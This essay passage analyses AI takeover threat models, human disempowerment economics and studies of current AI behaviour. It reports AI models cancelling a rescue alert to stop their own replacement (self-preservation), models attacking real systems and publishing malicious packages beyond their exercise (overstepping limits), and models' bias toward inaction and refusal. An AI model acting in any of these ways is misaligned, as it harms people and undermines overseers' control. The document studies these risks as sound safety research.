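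Another cause Christiano gives is the AI's weakness. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might kill people to win, to carry out a threat, or because it cannot otherwise be sure that they will not harm it. The third cause is that the AI wants something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data center. It might also dislike humans, or be too impatient to accept any delay.

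Christiano and Soares disagree about how long an AI in power would fear humans. Soares argued that it makes no sense to leave "clever antagonists at your rear" when killing them is easier than guarding them. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion added that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

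For an indifferent AI, the relevant comparison is Soares's, between the resources needed to guard people and those needed to kill them. If guarding them takes a trillionth of the AI's resources and killing them takes half a trillionth, the AI saves resources by killing them, however small both amounts are. Christiano's figures show only that an AI with some slight reason to spare people would have enough resources to guard them.

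### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for these causes. He calls his essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and his figures are best read as showing which assumptions matter. They cover misaligned AI systems in general after a takeover, including those that care a little about humans. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause | Deaths | Extinction | Method |
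|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% | Lethal neglect |
| The takeover itself, and holding on to power | 25% of people on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition | Mostly active killing |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Active killing |

To estimate the risk from industrial expansion, he starts with the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which he thinks is about 85 percent. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other systems, or never acts on such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70. He raises this a little because some systems might care much more about keeping people alive, and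 others might not want rapid growth. That leaves a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. On average, he expects it to kill about 30 percent of people.

The three extinction figures add up to 24 percent, and Greenblatt puts the total at about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50 percent.

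Some people would have died from more than one of these causes, so the split between killing and neglect depends on which cause is counted first. Industrial expansion accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points if it is counted first, but about 20 if takeover and hostile motives, which would probably come earlier, are counted before it. On Greenblatt's numbers, neither killing nor neglect clearly predominates.

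Greenblatt is much closer to Soares about an AI that is strictly indifferent to people. If AI systems held all power, did not care about people, and had no outside reason to spare them, he expects everyone to die, "probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion". His 50 percent estimate comes mostly from his belief that AI systems are unlikely to lack every motive to spare people.

That belief is also the easiest part to dispute. The reader who proposed the example with the stars accepted most of the framework but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. They thought the most likely reason for it to care was trade with aliens, and gave only about 1 percent to preferences picked up in training. If we replace Greenblatt's 85 percent with 10 to 15 percent and keep the other assumptions, industry would kill most people in nearly nine cases out of ten.

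Another problem is that the causes would affect one another. If an AI's factories made people's crops fail, those people would try to stop the factories. If they could do any damage, deaths that began as by-products could end as active killing, as on the Tasmanian frontier. Billions of people could die purely as by-products only if they were unable to resist in any way that mattered to the AI.

The heat calculation also makes a middle outcome, in which about half of humanity dies, look fairly unlikely for an indifferent AI. Warming would go from tolerable to unlivable in about three doublings, perhaps one to three years at the speeds Binder considers possible. The AI would have to stop growing within that period for a large part of humanity to die and the rest to survive. Greenblatt's average of 50 percent may therefore combine worlds in which few people die with worlds in which nearly everyone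 does.

### An AI that still needs human workers

An AI that seized power before it could run its own industry would have a strong reason to delay killing people, because it would soon stop working without those who supply its electricity and processors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people operate and repair the grids that power data centers. The processors in data centers last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies able to carry out each step. Engineers keep much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

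The AI might learn to do all this work without humans. But AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of success until it had tested every skill, and that humans would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its goals. Capable robots would not be enough either, since most people have hands that could do the work but still need years to learn it. The AI could try to persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, but they are spread over many companies and countries.

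A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the difficulties because it never treats them as problems the AI wants to solve. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the useful question was how many.

The argument about detection applies mainly before a takeover. An AI that already held power could openly test replacements for its human workers and keep the workers until the tests succeeded. That might not take long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a humanoid robot costing about $100,000 could earn enough in six months to pay for another. At that pace, a million robots would become a billion in five years. But chip making might take longer to master than most of the robots' work.

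Like the German officials in Łódź, the AI would have a reason to protect only the people it needed while it waited. At first it might have to spare many people besides its own workers, because engineers depend on farmers, doctors and truck drivers, and might stop working if their families starved. It would need fewer people as machines took over these jobs. It could also gradually abandon the people it no longer needed, much as employers might stop paying people replaced by AI even if no AI took power.

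An AI's weakness both protects and endangers people, because a weak AI needs human workers but also has more to fear from humans. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, though he notes that an AI might kill fewer to keep human allies for a time. The danger of active killing would be greatest if the AI stopped needing people while they could still hurt it.

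### Which method each assumption favors

| What the AI is like | Likeliest course | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, self-sufficient and safe from humans | Lethal neglect | It gains nothing by killing people, but it takes what they live on |
| Indifferent and self-sufficient, but people could still build a rival | Active killing | Survivors could cost it everything |
| One of several systems at war or in a race | Lethal neglect, and killing where people get in the way | It cannot afford to give up resources or time |
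| Dependent on human workers | Keeping workers alive; neglect or killing of others | It would fail without the workers |
| Slightly concerned about humans, patient and secure | Keeping people alive, perhaps in shelters | The cost is very small |
| Hostile to humans, or intent on changing them | Active killing, or alteration that amounts to it | The harm is part of its goal |

An AI that was indifferent to people and feared only that they might build a rival could either kill them or guard them until its own industry made Earth unlivable. The longer it had to guard them, the more likely it is that killing them would take less effort. If fast industrial growth made Earth unlivable in four years, guarding people might take so little effort that the AI would leave them to die of neglect. If that took forty years, because the AI grew slowly or built mainly in space, active killing would be more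 likely, as long as people could still build a rival.

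## Arguments about people who lose their income to AI

People could lose what keeps them alive without an AI seizing power. Markets, courts and elections could all continue while machines gradually became cheaper than people at every kind of work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could then lose their influence over the economy and the state, and in the worst case might be unable to meet their basic needs in a very rich world. Nobody would have to intend their deaths, which would result from withdrawal of subsistence, as wages and government support ended, and from resource diversion, as land and energy went to more profitable uses.

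### How people could lose both income and influence

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy mostly serves people because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and consumers have money mainly because about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If companies replace workers with AI, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, or to AI systems themselves if the law lets them own property. A company that kept its human staff out of kindness would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs.

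In the milder version of this future, people live on dividends or government payments. They may be better off than today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, they cannot afford necessities, either because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop maintaining supply chains for customers with so little to spend. Some things might still be cheap, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine people who have plenty of virtual entertainment but struggle to pay for food.

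A government could step in, but it would have less reason to than governments do now. Governments today need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and run government offices, and they have to avoid provoking a revolt. AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on their taxes. In the economic model described earlier, a ruler with an army of machines gained nothing by either killing or feeding powerless people who produced nothing.

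### When a wage no longer buys food

An invented example shows how ordinary market decisions could price people out of food. Suppose a hectare of cropland feeds five people. A farmer rents it for $500 a year, or $100 per person fed, and spends another $400 per person on labor, fertilizer and fuel. Food then costs $500 per person a year, which a worker earning $12,000 can easily afford.

AI companies then start buying all the electricity they can get. Solar panels on the same hectare produce a million kilowatt-hours a year. After paying for the panels, the landowner keeps one cent per kilowatt-hour, or $10,000 a year, and a farmer who wants the land has to match that. A machine that can do the worker's job costs $1,500 a year to run, so no employer will pay a person more than that.

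| Per person, per year (invented numbers) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on a fifth of a hectare | $100 | $2,000 |
| Other costs of growing food | $400 | $100 |
| Price of food | $500 | $2,100 |
| Wage | $12,000 | $1,500 |

Robots have cut the other costs of farming by three quarters, yet food costs four times as much as before. The worker is $600 short before paying for shelter.

The result depends on the price of electricity. If the landowner kept less than 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, food would cost less than the wage. It also depends on who owns the land. A worker who owned a fifth of a hectare could lease it for $2,000, buy food and have $1,400 left.

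Factories that made food from electricity would help even more. At the efficiency assumed in the previous section, they would use about 8,800 kilowatt-hours to feed one person for a year. At three cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $260, plus the cost of the factory. The solar panels would cover less than a hundredth of a hectare. So the worker would starve only if nobody built such factories, or if they turned out to be very expensive.

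Land is also unlikely to run short soon. Panels like these could produce all the electricity the world uses, roughly 30,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year, on less than 1 percent of its farmland. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise the growth in electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15 percent. At 3 percent, it would take about 170 years for the panels to need as much land as all of today's farms, and at 15 percent about 36 years, though companies would presumably cover deserts first.

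### Do wages have to fall that far?

Economists disagree about whether wages would fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), the argument starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of workers, K the stock of machines and buildings, and W the amount of land. The exponents add to 1, and each equals the share of income that goes to its input. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, adds to L. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aY/L.

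If workers and capital both multiply by g while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by g^(−c), where c is the share of income that goes to natural resources. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell puts that share at about 5 percent. On these numbers, wages would not collapse. A thousandfold increase in workers and capital would lower the wage by 29 percent, and a 41 percent improvement in technology would make up for it.

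The result is much worse for someone who has to rent land to grow food. Rent per unit of land is cY/W, so the wage divided by the rent is (a/c) × (W/L), which doesn't depend on technology. With a thousand times as many workers, a week's pay rents a thousandth as much land, so a field that once rented for one week's pay would take 19 years' pay. Better technology helps only if it lets people grow food on less land or none.

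Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for some years, but not forever, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. Wages could also fall early if AI workers multiplied faster than the railroads and factories they use. When all workers were human, starvation put a floor under wages, because deaths made labor scarcer. AI workers could fill the gap, so wages could stay low however many people died. Wages could then fall as far as the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

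Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which only computing power and human skill are scarce. In this model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Labor's share of income falls toward zero because computing power keeps growing, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI. This is because a small group of workers could, hypothetically, move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most to output, so these workers must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it.

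Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he says, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own the land. That is true of people as a group, but higher land rents would not help a tenant buy food. Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree mostly about how scarce land and energy will become and who will own them.

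*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that automation raises the rent on a fixed asset, such as land, only if total spending on automated goods falls. If goods become cheap and people respond by buying far more of them, they have no extra money to bid for land. But Song treats land as something people enjoy, like a good location. The model leaves out demand from companies that want land as an input to production, as in the solar example.

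Wages may also rise before they fall. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a model in which AI raises wages while it complements human workers and lowers them once it replaces them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income could survive even near full automation, if AI raised the productivity of the remaining human work fast enough. Lower wages would also slow automation, since they reduce what a company saves by replacing people. But workers would gain little if they kept their jobs only because their wages had fallen to about the cost of a machine. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how purchasing power could collapse through such wage cuts without mass layoffs.

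A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every task, both sides gain from trade when people do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Barnett accepts this but points out that people's gains need not be enough to live on. The essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* adds that an AI company can start another copy of its system instead of hiring a person. Comparative advantage would still hold even if human labor were worth a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

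### Critch and Tsimerman's scenario

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how such an economy could kill nearly everyone. It sorts possible futures by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself. In its example of a future where nobody intends to kill, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people befriend them. Campaigners win legal rights for robots in more and more countries. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon make up most of the world's producers, consumers and voters.

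Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and pollution that does not harm machines poisons people in some regions. People protest, but they have no money or votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years.

Lethal neglect becomes active killing when hungry people try to take back control, much as German officials in Warsaw added shooting to starvation. Critch and Tsimerman still call the outcome unintentional. By their rule, an extinction is intentional if it results from an intent to kill even some people, but here most people die because the farms are gone. The distinction is less clear if the protesters could have restored the farms, because killing them would then be part of the reason everyone else starved.

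Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility, in answer to people who ask how AI could cause extinction. Its weakest step is that people give robots the vote, which they would have many chances to refuse. The robots soon outnumber people, whose votes then lose their value. The robots also pledge to give their earnings to charity, and Critch and Tsimerman do not explain why none of that money buys food. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require robots to vote, since in their account governments can stop depending on voters while elections continue.

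### Could people live on what they own?

Barnett thinks people could live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he does not predict starvation. The fullest statement of this view is *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. It argues that automation would make the world so rich that even a little capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. It concedes that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", but says this risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

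Even in the United States, a large minority of people own very little. According to Trammell, about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent own no stocks. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house adds nothing to an automated economy. Farmland, however, might become far more valuable. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so a family that owns a house could fare very differently from one that put the same savings into land.

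People in poor countries would have less protection. Their economies have been catching up by putting cheap labor to better use, and they can't keep doing this once machines replace labor. Natural resources may not make up for the loss, since foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

Property also protects people only while someone enforces their rights to it. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* criticizes economists for taking this enforcement for granted, since in practice "private property depends on power". For example, the Yuki had a reservation, but ranchers still grazed their herds on it.

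### Could governments support everyone?

A much richer world could feed everyone with a small part of its income. At the high price in the example, food for everyone alive would cost about $17 trillion a year. That is about 15 percent of current world output, and would be about 1.5 percent if output rose tenfold. Barnett and colleagues calculate that a tenfold increase in US output and tax revenue could pay everyone over 18 a pension of more than $150,000 a year.

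They also point out that rich countries spent less than 10 percent of national income on social programs in the early twentieth century and now spend 15 to 35 percent. But spending grew while governments needed healthy workers and soldiers, so the trend cannot show what governments would do without that need.

Their other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on at least $5,700 a month. Qatar is good evidence that a state can generously support people whose labor it hardly needs. But this support depends heavily on whom the state counts as a citizen, since the migrants who do most of the work cannot claim most of these benefits.

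Raising money to support people who lose their income to AI could be harder than distributing it. Trammell warns that owners of capital could move their investments to avoid taxes. At a 5 percent annual return, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax country. At a 100 percent return, it would take a year. Moving would also be easier because robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers.

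Landowners cannot avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad. Trammell thinks a tax on natural resources would raise too little to limit inequality while they earn only 5 percent of income, but preventing starvation takes much less money. In the solar example, a 30 percent tax on rent would cover the $600 shortfall of all five people whom each hectare used to feed. If land became so scarce that people could not afford food, a tax on it would raise a lot of money, so a government that let them starve would be choosing not to collect it.

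### Would voters still have power?

Barnett and colleagues think voters would insist on such taxes. They argue that if the rich had as much political influence as people suppose, they would have abolished progressive taxation long ago. Trammell adds that redistribution should become easier under democracy, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work.

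Pensioners are the best evidence that people do not have to be useful to a state to get food from it. They do little paid work and seldom serve in armies, yet every rich democracy feeds them. Governments also support disabled people and children.

But these groups live among workers who vote, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone lived on government payments, nobody could pressure the government by striking or withholding taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy would shift the whole risk onto the state and give it power over people who need its payments to live. Seats in a parliament have not always been enough to protect people, as Irish members sat in the British parliament throughout the famine but lacked the votes to change the policy.

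Trammell suggests that people could keep political power without being useful if they could still do serious damage. A ruler has to buy off a population that can disrupt power plants or data centers. This protection is dangerous because the threat of rebellion also gives the ruler a motive to kill them, as in the economic model described earlier.

### What would have to fail

For a person to starve in a rich, automated economy, several protections would have to fail together:

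- The person's work would have to earn less than the price of food.
- They would have to own too little to live on, or lose what they owned.
- Relatives and charities would have to be unable or unwilling to help.
- Their own government would have to lack the money or the will to support them, and foreign governments would have to refuse.
- They would have to be unable to grow food or move somewhere better.

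These failures are linked. If robots elsewhere took over the sewing from a poor country that depends on clothing exports, workers would lose their wages, the relatives who might have helped them would lose theirs, and the government would lose tax revenue. The country may have no data centers to tax, and richer countries may have closed their borders. People there could go hungry while citizens of rich countries retired early. If foreign governments merely watched, their conduct would resemble Marcus's third degree, indifference. If they also let their companies keep buying up the country's farmland for solar panels after reports of famine, their conduct would be closer to the second degree.

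Extinction would require much more. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people could permanently lose control of their future and still be alive and prosperous. They also argue that each step from disruption to extinction needs its own argument, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Landowners, and farmers who eat what they grow, could survive a famine among people without income unless they also lost their land, by force or through pollution or heat like that described in the previous section.

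People would have one protection for as long as AI systems depended on them to keep running. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that compete to multiply and humans who can repair and fund the systems that have helped them. If the systems cannot recover from failures without human help, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and in the model they never drive human numbers to zero. Once they can repair themselves and grow without people, that limit disappears. People could still favor helpful systems, but checking which ones deserve support takes effort, and everyone benefits from the checking even if they leave it to others. Lo and Zhao find that people may therefore stop checking, and that being helpful then no longer gives AI systems an advantage.

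## How current AI systems act when people may die

Researchers have done some of the checking that Lo and Zhao have in mind, but little of it concerns situations in which people may die. They have asked AI models to answer moral dilemmas, put a model in a fictional scenario where it can let a man suffocate, and examined several real break-ins. No current system holds power over a population, and none is indifferent in the sense used here. Companies build language models from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which takes the value of human life for granted, and then train them to avoid harm. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of what an indifferent AI would do, but better evidence of when the concern for people that developers tried to instill fails to prevent harm.

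### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested language models for this bias and compared them with people.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, four AI models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 questions that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic and Llama 3.1 from Meta. They were more altruistic than people on the questions about the common good. On the dilemmas,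 they favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule.

The effect is clearest in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that does a lot of good. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

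The models had a second bias, toward answering "no". A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a call to help a roommate, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. In everyday dilemmas adapted from the forum Reddit, this bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the models, compared with 4.6 points in people.

Training as a chatbot probably caused both biases. In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and only the one Meta had trained as a chatbot showed the biases. The other two were a version without that training and one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. If the preference for inaction comes from chatbot training, an AI with a different training history might not have it.

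*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 218 dilemmas and 13 models, some of them newer. Each dilemma has two versions with the same two possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second, so it has followed the default rather than a view about what should happen to the deer.

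| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Larger models were less biased toward inaction than smaller ones from the same family. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash erred more often toward action. GPT-4o was one of the four models Cheung and colleagues tested, but it had the lowest rate here, so the size of the bias evidently depends a good deal on the dilemmas and their wording.

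These rates may overstate omission bias, partly because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas that tend to expose it. In a random sample from their larger pool, eight models averaged 17 percent instead of 30. "No" is also the inactive answer in both versions, so the results cannot separate a preference for inaction from the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues had no human participants to compare the models with.

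The main test also required an immediate yes or no. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step first, the average share of cases in which they chose inaction in both versions fell from 30 to 14 percent, but the share in which they chose action in both rose from 6 to 14 percent. When the models had to give a tentative answer before considering the reversed situation, inaction rose to 57 percent.

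A preference for inaction protects people only if they would survive if nothing changed. Suppose the minister who fed the cotton pickers had put a model strongly biased toward inaction in charge of the grain stores. If trucks left every week unless the model stopped them, the pickers would eat, but they might starve if the model had to approve each shipment. The same bias would make the model slow to order a massacre and slow to interrupt a famine. But these experiments record answers to written questions, in which the model has no task of its own to complete and nothing to gain from anyone's death.

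### The executive in the server room

In 2025 Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where they could read email and carry out commands, and gave them a task and a reason to get someone out of the way. Salib (2025) describes the most extreme scenario in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. An executive named Kyle, who plans to replace the model, is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic alert would bring the emergency services, but the model monitors such alerts and can cancel any it considers unimportant.

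On average, the models canceled the alert about 60 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 94 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the step was severe but "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe".

Canceling the alert is lethal neglect, because the model withheld the help Kyle needed but did not trap him. It is also intentional by the earlier test of aim. Kyle could still have replaced the model if he had survived, so the plan required him to die, or at least to stay in the room. Soares expects an AI to have this motive just after a takeover, when people can still threaten it. The scenario does not show whether a model would prefer direct killing or neglect, since the models could not kill Kyle directly.

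The models here also did the opposite of what omission bias would predict. Help would have come by default, and they intervened to prevent it. Caution that a model learns from conversations may not carry over to work in which it has tools and a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this, tracing the failures of the Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own.

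The programmer Simon Willison called the server-room scenario "particularly contrived". Anthropic had designed its scenarios to leave a model with few options besides accepting its replacement or harming someone. Critics had complained that similar earlier experiments pushed models toward bad behavior, for instance by telling them that nothing mattered except their goal. Salib thinks this study avoided that problem because Anthropic gave the models either no goal or an ordinary one that it didn't rank above everything else. He accepts that the percentages are a poor forecast of how models would behave in a real office, because the tests gave them so few options.

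A model might also have recognized the story as a test. When Anthropic told models to consider whether it was one before acting, they did less harm in the runs where they suspected a test. Salib infers that models might behave worse in real life than in an experiment. They might instead behave better, since a model that takes Kyle for a fictional character may see no reason to save him.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude similarly treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in one, a pattern it had probably learned from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI another name. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the harm, even though the stories did not resemble the tests. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model that treated a real emergency as fiction could cancel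 a real alert. The experiments also used Claude models, so the explanation may not hold for DeepSeek-R1.

Newer Claude models do much better on the related tests that Kutasov and colleagues report, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice, worked just as well.

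However, a good score can be misleading when the test resembles a model's training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

None of these three tests involves a death, so they cannot show how often a newer model would cancel the alert. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from its attempted-murder scenario for Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model's output often mentioned being in a test, and that Anthropic suspected the model also detected the test when its output did not mention it. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent "behavior in the real extreme situations" that the scenarios imitate.

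### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 several models did real damage while writing, and perhaps believing, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July. A longer Anthropic assessment added a fourth in September.

In each case, a Claude model was working on an exercise that required it to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. An outside company had built the exercises. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left the connection open. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

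Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, then downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

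Nobody died, but the incident is relevant here because the harm was a side effect of pursuing the flag. The models' plans would have worked just as well if nobody had owned the computers. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between copies of the model. It did find recklessness, meaning that the models were ready to keep pursuing the task even if this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they tended to read evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

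In July Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew this explanation. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding work, and were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

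These models still showed some concern for other people. Mythos 5 stopped when investigators gave it unmistakable proof that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, though in most reruns it continued. An indifferent AI would probably have carried on in all three cases. But the models' concern depended on whether they accepted that the people existed, and they often avoided that conclusion in their reasoning.

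Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would treat real victims.

The incidents also happened under unusual conditions. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and the models had instructions to attack something. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But the first stage of that search flagged only about 2 percent of the transcripts for signs of internet access, so most of the models presumably could not reach any outsider.

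Anthropic was judging its own products, although it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation. Anthropic's findings also do not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it again took unauthorized actions.

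### Deaths in ordinary use

AI systems have contributed to deaths outside the laboratory, mostly through error. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and nearly fatal incidents. Self-driving cars were involved in well over 30 fatal accidents, most of them in Teslas, though it is often unclear whether the car was driving itself at the time. About 15 incidents involved military robots or other military uses of AI. These come closest to active killing, but in almost all of them a person decided to attack.

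A few cases look more like withdrawal of subsistence. They involve software that set staffing levels in a care home, ranked patients waiting for a liver transplant, or checked the identity of people claiming welfare. Tuovinen notes that such systems are meant to protect people but can endanger them if they are inaccurate or biased, and that the part AI played is not always clear. The people affected depended on a service that could fail them without anyone wishing them harm. Unlike people living under an AI that controlled everything, they could still appeal to officials and managers with the power to overrule the software.

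## Whether the difference changes the outcome

Lethal neglect usually leaves people more time than active killing does, and they can use it to flee, find food or get help. If faulty software drops a patient from a waiting list, for example, the patient may still have weeks to appeal. This extra time is largely why famines have tended to kill a smaller share of a population than genocides have. The gap narrows when people cannot leave, and it could disappear if an AI left nobody outside the affected population who could help.

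### Death rates and durations

The table lists seven cases in order of how fast people died. *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda, 2007) gives the figures for China, Ireland and Leningrad, and *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* (Tammes, 2022) gives those for the Netherlands and Rwanda. The other two rows use the counts given earlier for a French psychiatric hospital and a German prison camp in Namibia. The last column shows the share who died divided by the number of months.

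| Case | Main cause of death | Share who died | Duration | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | Famine | 2% | 3 years | 0.06% |
| Ireland, 1846–52 | Famine | 12% | 7 years | 0.14% |
| Leningrad, 1941–44 | Hunger under siege | 33% | 29 months | 1.1% |
| Jews in the Netherlands, 1942–45 | Deportation and killing | 72% | 34 months | 2.1% |
| Le Vinatier hospital, 1942 | Hunger and cold | 42% | 12 months | 3.5% |
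| Shark Island camp, 1906–07 | Hunger, cold and forced labor | 57% | 8 months | 7% |
| Tutsi in Rwanda, 1994 | Massacre | 86% | 100 days | 26% |

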